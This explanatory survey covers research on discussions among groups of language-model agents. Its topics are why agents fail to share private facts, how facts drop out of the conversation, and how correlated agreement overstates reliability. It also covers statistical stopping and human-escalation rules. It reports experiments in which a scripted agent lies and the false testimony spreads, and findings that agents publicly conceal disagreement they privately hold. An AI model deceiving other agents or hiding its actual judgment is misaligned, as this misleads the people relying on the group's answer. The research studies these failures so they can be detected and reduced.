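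Most HiddenBench tasks have three options, so guessing would score about 33 percent. The average model did slightly worse than that after discussion. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer one had the same problem. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), groups of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents chose the right option in 24.6 percent of discussions, although the model scored 89.7 percent when it read all the facts.

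### Failing to share or failing to reason

A group may answer wrongly because it never heard the deciding facts, or because it heard them and drew the wrong conclusion. Giving every agent all the facts at the start helps separate these explanations, because any remaining errors must come from reasoning. For the 15 models, such errors lower accuracy by about 19 percentage points, and dividing the facts among the agents lowers it by another 51.

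Some of those 51 points could still come from mistakes in using what others said, since a conversation may be harder to reason from than a list. Li and colleagues therefore made each agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from not sharing them.

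Imel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the private facts and found only 1.7 percent of them stated in full in the DeepSeek discussions. The search missed paraphrases, so agents probably shared more than that, but a second test supports the finding that they shared little. A fresh copy of the model that read the whole discussion chose the right option 25.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for a copy that read no discussion.

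HiddenBench's prompt probably contributes to this. It asks for messages of one or two sentences and doesn't tell agents that their information differs. An agent typically has about five facts and can't tell which one is private. If it briefly defends its choice, it will naturally leave the private fact out.

HiddenBench also can't show whether agents judge facts well, because its private facts always lead to the right answer. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.3 percent when it read only the private facts and 5.6 percent when it read only the shared ones. They then wrote tasks in which the private facts could also mislead. On those tasks, keeping the rarest facts worked no better than keeping facts at random.

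Agents may hold back their disagreement as well as their facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for a private answer in each round alongside their public one. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer with probability c, and then also adopts it privately with probability a. Agents that see open disagreement move toward the right answer at a net rate γ. A small minority with the right answer grows only if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means

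c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority can win if agents hide their disagreement less than 55 percent of the time. With a = 0.9, the limit falls to 40 percent.

Tests with nine models mostly fitted this prediction, with discussion helping less the further a group was above its limit. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. But the formula leaves out evidence, and groups recovered from wrong majorities more often than it predicted, which happened when agents shared their private facts.

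On a hiring task, models that reason before answering tended to share findings that supported their own choice. Compared with the older GPT-4o-mini, they less often shared enough evidence to identify the right answer, but they were more likely to answer correctly when they had enough.

### Facts that drop out of the conversation

Even a fact that an agent has stated can later disappear from the discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this *factual attrition* in *The Deliberative Illusion*. They studied discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split each background text into short, separately checkable facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned yes or no answer. After each of three rounds, a judge model listed the facts in the agents' latest messages.

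The researchers measured survival with the *Jaccard index*, the number of facts two sets have in common divided by the number in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

X contains the facts the agents received, and Y contains the facts in their latest messages. If the group starts with ten facts and repeats six of them, J is 0.6. Wan and colleagues also calculated J for each agent separately, but that version lowers an agent's score when it learns facts from its peers. An agent that keeps its own four facts and adds four from its peers scores 4/8 = 0.5. The score for the whole group avoids this problem.

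When every agent read all the others, the group figure for critical facts in news stories started at almost exactly 1 for all three models. After three rounds, it had fallen to 0.32 for GPT-4.1, 0.65 for Gemini 3 and 0.72 for Qwen 3.5. Over the same rounds, the GPT-4.1 agents' yes-or-no answers became more alike.

Discussion caused most of GPT-4.1's loss of critical facts. Agents that wrote for three rounds without reading one another lost 19.2 percent of them, compared with 67.8 percent for agents that discussed. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a fact counts as lost if no agent repeats it, even if the agents took it into account. To test whether the losses mattered, the researchers chose moral cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. Groups judged 19.2 percent of these cases incorrectly. The single model would probably also have made some errors on a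 second attempt, so lost facts need not explain all of the groups' errors.

Prompting agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but hardly any more facts. Wan and colleagues report that mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 slowed the loss, with a final figure of 0.60. The three models' separate figures average 0.56, so the mixture itself may have added little.

### Tracing true and false testimony

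Yan and colleagues followed individual pieces of testimony from agent to agent. In their 120 stories about a moved object, none of the five agents saw every move, but their combined observations were enough to work out where the object was. Two agents saw the last move. One always told the truth, but the other, the key witness, lied in one version of each story. The lie cut the share of groups in which a majority chose the true location from 72.5 to 14.2 percent.

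The researchers examined every public statement by the three agents that had not seen the last move. They recorded whether each statement referred to a witness's testimony and whether it endorsed the location the witness gave. They also counted how many steps each statement was from the testimony. A direct reference counted as one step, a reference to another agent's message about the testimony as two, and so on.

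When a witness lied, agents referred to the true and false testimony about equally often, but the share of statements endorsing the false one reached 70.7 percent, compared with 25.4 percent for the true one. Of the agents that had taken up only the true testimony in round 1, 83 percent had also taken up the false one by round 2, while 38 percent of those that started with only the false one had also taken up the true one. By round 3, among agents that had taken up only one testimony, the false one had traveled 2.66 steps on average, compared with 1.33 for the true one.

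Yan and colleagues say that the false testimony spread further because agents adopted it more readily, but that doesn't explain why they did. The lies probably seemed more recent. In a third of the stories, the liar invented an extra move. If the honest witness saw a ball go from a box to a basket, the liar said that it then went back to the box. Both reports could be true if the ball ended up in the box, so an agent that trusted everyone should have chosen the false location. In the other stories, the liar also passed off old information as new. A true report of a later move might have spread just as far.

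The lie caused most of its harm as soon as the agents heard it. When a GPT-5.5 key witness left without testifying, 93 of 120 groups still found the true location, so the others had enough evidence without its testimony. When it testified falsely and then left, the success rate was 46.7 percentage points lower.

Adding three agents with no evidence of their own made majorities for the false location 90 percent less common, but it also made majorities for the true location less common.

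### Drawing out the missing facts

Telling agents to share their evidence gives mixed results. On three HiddenBench tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that they had different information raised their accuracy after discussion from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their evidence before recommending an option. The resulting transcripts raised a reader's accuracy by 30.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B but made no clear difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

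Instructing one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2 percent but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent, perhaps because the Gemini agents were already sharing what they knew.

Li and colleagues got larger gains by separating the exchange of facts from the decision. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the strongest evidence and remaining doubts, and voted. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 80.0 percent for GPT-4.1, from 17.3 to 72.7 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3 to 74.3 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

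The starting figures look unusually low compared with the 55.0 percent that Gemini-2.5-Flash scored after ordinary discussion of all 65 tasks. The ordinary discussions in this test may have used a different setup, so the true improvement could be smaller.

Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, decides during the discussion which agent should speak and what it should do. After every message, the agents report their credences, and a controller then asks one of them to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact or share its most useful evidence. The controller asks for facts from the agent that has spoken least, because that agent is the most likely to have something left to share. It also checks for premature consensus, which it defines as an average credence above 0.70 in one option early in the discussion, when the latest message added little evidence.

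Across 12 models, the version with simple fixed rules averaged 83 percent accuracy, compared with about 26 percent when agents took turns in a fixed order. Removing the request that brings in quiet agents reduced accuracy most, which suggests that much of the benefit came from getting agents to share their private facts.

Consilience also beat agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them, by 13 points on average. This comparison is less reliable because the two sets of scores seem to cover different numbers of tasks. The Consilience scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 tasks, while the comparison scores fit the full 65. The Consilience agents also had several rounds to think. A control in which agents with all the facts reflected for several rounds without discussion would show how much of the lead came from the extra time.

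Asking for a specific fact can also help when messages must be short. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of up to 64 entries and told another the number of the entry it needed. With 64 tokens for messages, Qwen agents answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent asked first, compared with 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. Agents running a small Gemma model often left the number out of their question and gained nothing from asking. A compact code that fitted the whole table into one message worked as well as asking.

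Sharing more facts does not guarantee a better decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model led discussions among people doing hidden-profile tasks. The groups shared more facts and a wider range of them, but according to Imel and colleagues, their final decisions did not improve.

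## How much is agreement worth as evidence, and when should discussion stop?

When three agents give the same answer to a true-or-false question, the reliability of that answer depends on how they reached it, which an observer can't tell from the matching answers alone. Suppose each agent is right 80 percent of the time. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right on 51.2 percent of questions (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8 percent (0.2³), so a unanimous answer is right 98.5 percent of the time (51.2 / 52). If two of the agents copy the third, a unanimous answer is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single agent's answer.

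For K independent agents that are each right with probability p, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous answer is right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

Independent agents should often disagree. If 20 independent agents are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is almost always right, but at least two agents vote for each side on about 61 percent of questions. When a large group of imperfect agents nearly always agrees, either the questions are easy or the agents are not independent.

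### Effective independent voters

To measure dependence, give each agent a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correlation between two agents' scores across many questions is ρ. It is 0 if knowing that one agent is right says nothing about the other, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. A group of n agents is then worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The number of *effective independent voters*, n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), is the number of independent agents whose average score would vary as much as the group's does. The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. One agent's score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p) / n. A correlation of ρ between the scores multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

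For three agents, ρ = 0 gives 3 / 1 = 3 voters, ρ = 0.25 gives 3 / 1.5 = 2, and ρ = 0.9 gives 3 / 2.8 ≈ 1.07. Adding agents doesn't help much, because n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.25, ten agents count as about 3.1 voters and a million count as about 4.

The next table shows how dependence among agents affects the value of their agreement. It is for three agents, each right 80 percent of the time. It uses a simple model of dependence from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), in which all the agents copy a single answer with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently.

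| ρ | Effective voters | Group is unanimous | Majority is right | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 52% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 64% | 87% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 95% | 81% | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The more often these agents agree, the less their agreement means.

The number of effective voters does not fully determine a vote's accuracy. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which concerns trading signals, considers agents whose mistakes coincide because some questions are harder than others. With the same 80 percent accuracy and ρ = 0.25, its formula gives the majority an accuracy of 84 percent instead of 87. It is therefore best to use n_eff to measure redundancy and to measure accuracy separately.

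### How many voters remain after a discussion?

Batra and colleagues calculated the number of effective voters in the twelve-round discussions in MAD Bench, using contested questions with an answer key. By the last round, three agents that had talked were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 in the reflection control. Most of the loss happened in the first three rounds, after which the discussing groups were worth between 1.15 and 1.33.

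The n_eff figures for discussion follow almost automatically from unanimity. If three agents always finish with the same answer, they are always right or wrong together, so n_eff is 1 whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Even a group that pooled its private facts perfectly would score 1, so a low score doesn't show that the discussion went badly. It means that an observer should count the group's final answer once, and trust it according to how often such answers have been right on similar questions.

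The reflection figures are more informative about the models because those agents never communicated. Over all the questions with an answer key, including those where the agents agreed from the start, reflecting agents were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters after three rounds, well short of three. Copies of a model write their answers separately, but the same questions are hard for all of them.

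They also tend to make the same mistake on a hard question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked models the same question many times and studied cases where the most common answer was wrong. They then simulated independent answers by drawing each option at the rate the model had chosen it in other runs. The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers for five models with public weights, and 81 to 93 percent of it for GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice science questions. A model that prefers one wrong answer can thus produce a strong false consensus without any discussion.

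*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of up to 30 agents. On difficult exam questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.97 for agreement before any discussion, where 1 is complete agreement. After discussion, even the largest groups' answers were only about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents. Combining three model families raised that limit to about 1.9. On math problems, the answers of 30 reflecting agents were as varied as those of about 6 independent agents, compared with 1.8 for 30 discussing agents. However, these figures count different answers, and wrong answers to a math problem can be almost any number, so they overstate the amount of independent evidence.

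Using different models doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models did not communicate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

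### Stopping at unanimity

Many systems end a discussion as soon as all the agents agree, which risks accepting a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* measured this risk with three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) on 4,158 ten-option exam questions. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by round 3 they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of those, or 23.9 percent. The rate ranged from 12.1 percent in mathematics to 34.8 percent in law.

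In total, the agents ended up unanimously wrong on 586 questions, so the other 117 came from the 2,195 questions on which they had agreed from the start, a rate of 5.3 percent. Agreement before discussion was a much better sign of a right answer than agreement that formed during it. This is partly because agents agree immediately on easy questions, but an observer can use the signal whatever its cause, as long as the system records the agents' initial answers as well as the final consensus.

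### Acting only when one answer remains

*From Debate to Decision* proposes a stricter condition for acting on a group's answer. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that produces a set of plausible answers instead of a single one:

1. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the system averages them.
2. For n calibration questions with known answers, the system calculates 1 minus the average probability that the agents gave to the right option. A high score means that the group nearly dismissed the right answer.
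3. It sorts these scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q. The number α is the error rate that the user will tolerate. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

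In the final round, with α = 0.05, an option needed an average probability of at least 0.26 to stay in the set in mathematics, but only 0.005 in engineering. The engineering threshold was so low because the groups had given some of the right answers almost no probability in calibration. Suppose the agents give three options average probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. In mathematics, only the first option would stay in the set and the system would act on it, but in engineering the system would keep all three and ask a person.

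The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, even if the agents' stated probabilities are inaccurate. But the calibration questions and the new ones must be *exchangeable*, meaning that they could have come from one shuffled pile, so calibrating on last year's exam and testing on this year's could break the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all questions. An answer standing alone in its set may be right less than 95 percent of the time, because large sets can make up for mistakes in small ones. On law questions, the sets contained nearly seven of the ten options on average.

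The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. A system that stops at the first round with a single remaining answer has several chances to stop on a wrong one. With four rounds, a cautious fix would be to use α = 0.0125 in each, which keeps the chance of an error in at least one round below 5 percent but makes the sets larger.

In the final round, the sets held more than one answer in 81.9 percent of the 586 cases in which the agents were unanimous but wrong, so the method would have sent those cases to a person. It would also have sent 31.9 percent of the 3,434 cases in which they were unanimous and right. About 96 percent of the unanimous answers it would have acted on were right, compared with 85 percent of all unanimous answers.

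A much simpler rule, acting only when the top option had an average probability of at least 0.95, did nearly as well. It held back 79.4 percent of the wrong cases and 26.8 percent of the right ones, and about 95 percent of the remaining answers were right. The advantages of the conformal method are its guarantee and the short list it gives the reviewer.

Neither rule can catch a wrong answer when the agents are as confident in it as in a right one. In mathematics, the conformal method flagged only 11.4 percent of the unanimous wrong answers. In law it flagged 97.5 percent of them, but also 95.9 percent of the right ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two.

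### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* adapts a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for deciding when to stop collecting data, the *sequential probability-ratio test*. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions agree, from 0 to 1. The system compares how likely that score would be if the agents had converged (f₁) and if they had not (f₀), and adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

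Λ = log [f₁(s₁) / f₀(s₁)] + log [f₁(s₂) / f₀(s₂)] + …

where s₁ is the score in the first round of discussion, s₂ the score in the next, and so on. If α is the tolerated chance of declaring convergence wrongly and β the tolerated chance of missing it, the two thresholds are

A = log [(1 − β) / α] and B = log [β / (1 − α)]

The discussion stops with "consensus" when Λ reaches the upper threshold A and with "no consensus" when it falls to the lower threshold B. It continues while Λ is between them, for at most eight rounds. If both error rates are 5 percent, the thresholds are about 2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to odds of 19 to 1 either way. In one of the paper's simulated settings, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to Λ and ends the discussion at once. A score of 0.65 adds 1.50, so it takes two such rounds to pass the threshold, at 2.99.

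The paper then tested the rule on groups made up of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 200 questions per task. The researcher estimated f₁ from calibration discussions that ended in right answers and f₀ from those that ended in wrong ones, so that "consensus" would mean useful agreement.

| | School mathematics: accuracy | Model calls per question | Exam questions: accuracy | Model calls per question |
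|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of discussion | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential rule | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

In mathematics, the rule stopped discussion after 1.01 rounds on average and saved almost three quarters of the calls that five rounds would have taken. On exam questions, it ran to the eight-round limit 99.5 percent of the time. The average judge score was 0.95 for discussions that ended wrong and 0.93 for those that ended right, so the score could not have separated them, however many rounds were run. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically clear. A vote among three agents that never talked used the least compute, and neither form of discussion improved on it.

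The mathematics result also depends on very little calibration data. Each task had 40 calibration questions, and at 99 percent accuracy those would include at most one wrong discussion, so the estimate of the scores that wrong discussions receive can hardly be reliable.

The exam result shows why such a rule can confirm that agents agree without confirming that they are right. The judge compares the agents' positions with one another, and three agents that share a mistake agree as closely as three that are right. The 5 percent error rates limit how often the rule misreads the scores, but they limit how often it accepts a wrong answer only if agreement on a wrong answer produces different scores from agreement on a right one.

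The error rates also depend on each round providing an independent score. But a group that agrees in one round will probably agree in the next, and the rule counts the repeated agreement as new evidence. In simulations, raising the correlation between successive scores from 0 to 0.6 increased the actual error rates from under 2 percent to about 7 percent.

### Deciding by consensus or by vote

A group can also stop by voting, which lets it decide while its members still disagree. *Voting or Consensus?* compared three consensus rules with four kinds of voting, using three Llama 3 8B agents with expert personas. The table shows the average percentage of right answers, except for reading comprehension, where it shows the average overlap with the right answer.

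| Task | Type | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General exam questions | Knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder exam questions | Knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science | Knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | Reasoning | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Questions that take several steps | Reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries | Reasoning | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on knowledge tasks but 13.2 points lower on reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that consensus makes several agents check each fact, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. But voting's advantage comes entirely from two of the three reasoning tasks. Even in reading comprehension, consensus did better on questions that the text did not answer. The differences on knowledge tasks are small, and scores often varied by two or three points between runs.

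Groups deciding by consensus stopped after 1.42 rounds on average, while voting groups took 3.38 because they could not vote until after the third. In a separate test, accuracy fell slightly as agents talked for longer before voting, so the delay may have lowered the voting groups' accuracy. Applying both kinds of rule to the same transcripts would remove this difference in length.

The agents were so agreeable that they often approved every answer under approval voting, which lets each agent vote for as many answers as it likes. Under this method, 59 percent of discussions ended without a decision.

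The researchers also found that keeping agents apart for longer helped. On the multi-step questions, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average when every agent drafted its own answer before the discussion. It rose by 7.4 points when agents never conversed and saw only the solutions from the previous round. In both cases, the agents' final answers were also less alike.

### What to report about a group's agreement

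The earlier protocol for comparing true and false claims already calls for the rates of consensus and wrong unanimity, on all questions and on contested ones, alongside a vote and a reflection control. To show what the agreement is worth, a report should also include:

- **ρ and the number of effective voters**, in round 0, after discussion and after reflection, with confidence intervals. Researchers should calculate ρ from whether agents are right, not from whether they accept a claim. Accurate agents accept true claims together and reject false ones together, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling the two kinds makes such agents look far more correlated than they are.
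- **The stopping rule**, with its round limit, the share of groups that reached the limit, and the number of model calls per question.
- **The errors of any rule that decides when to act.** Give the share of wrong unanimous answers that it caught, the share of right ones that it held back, and the number and source of the calibration questions.
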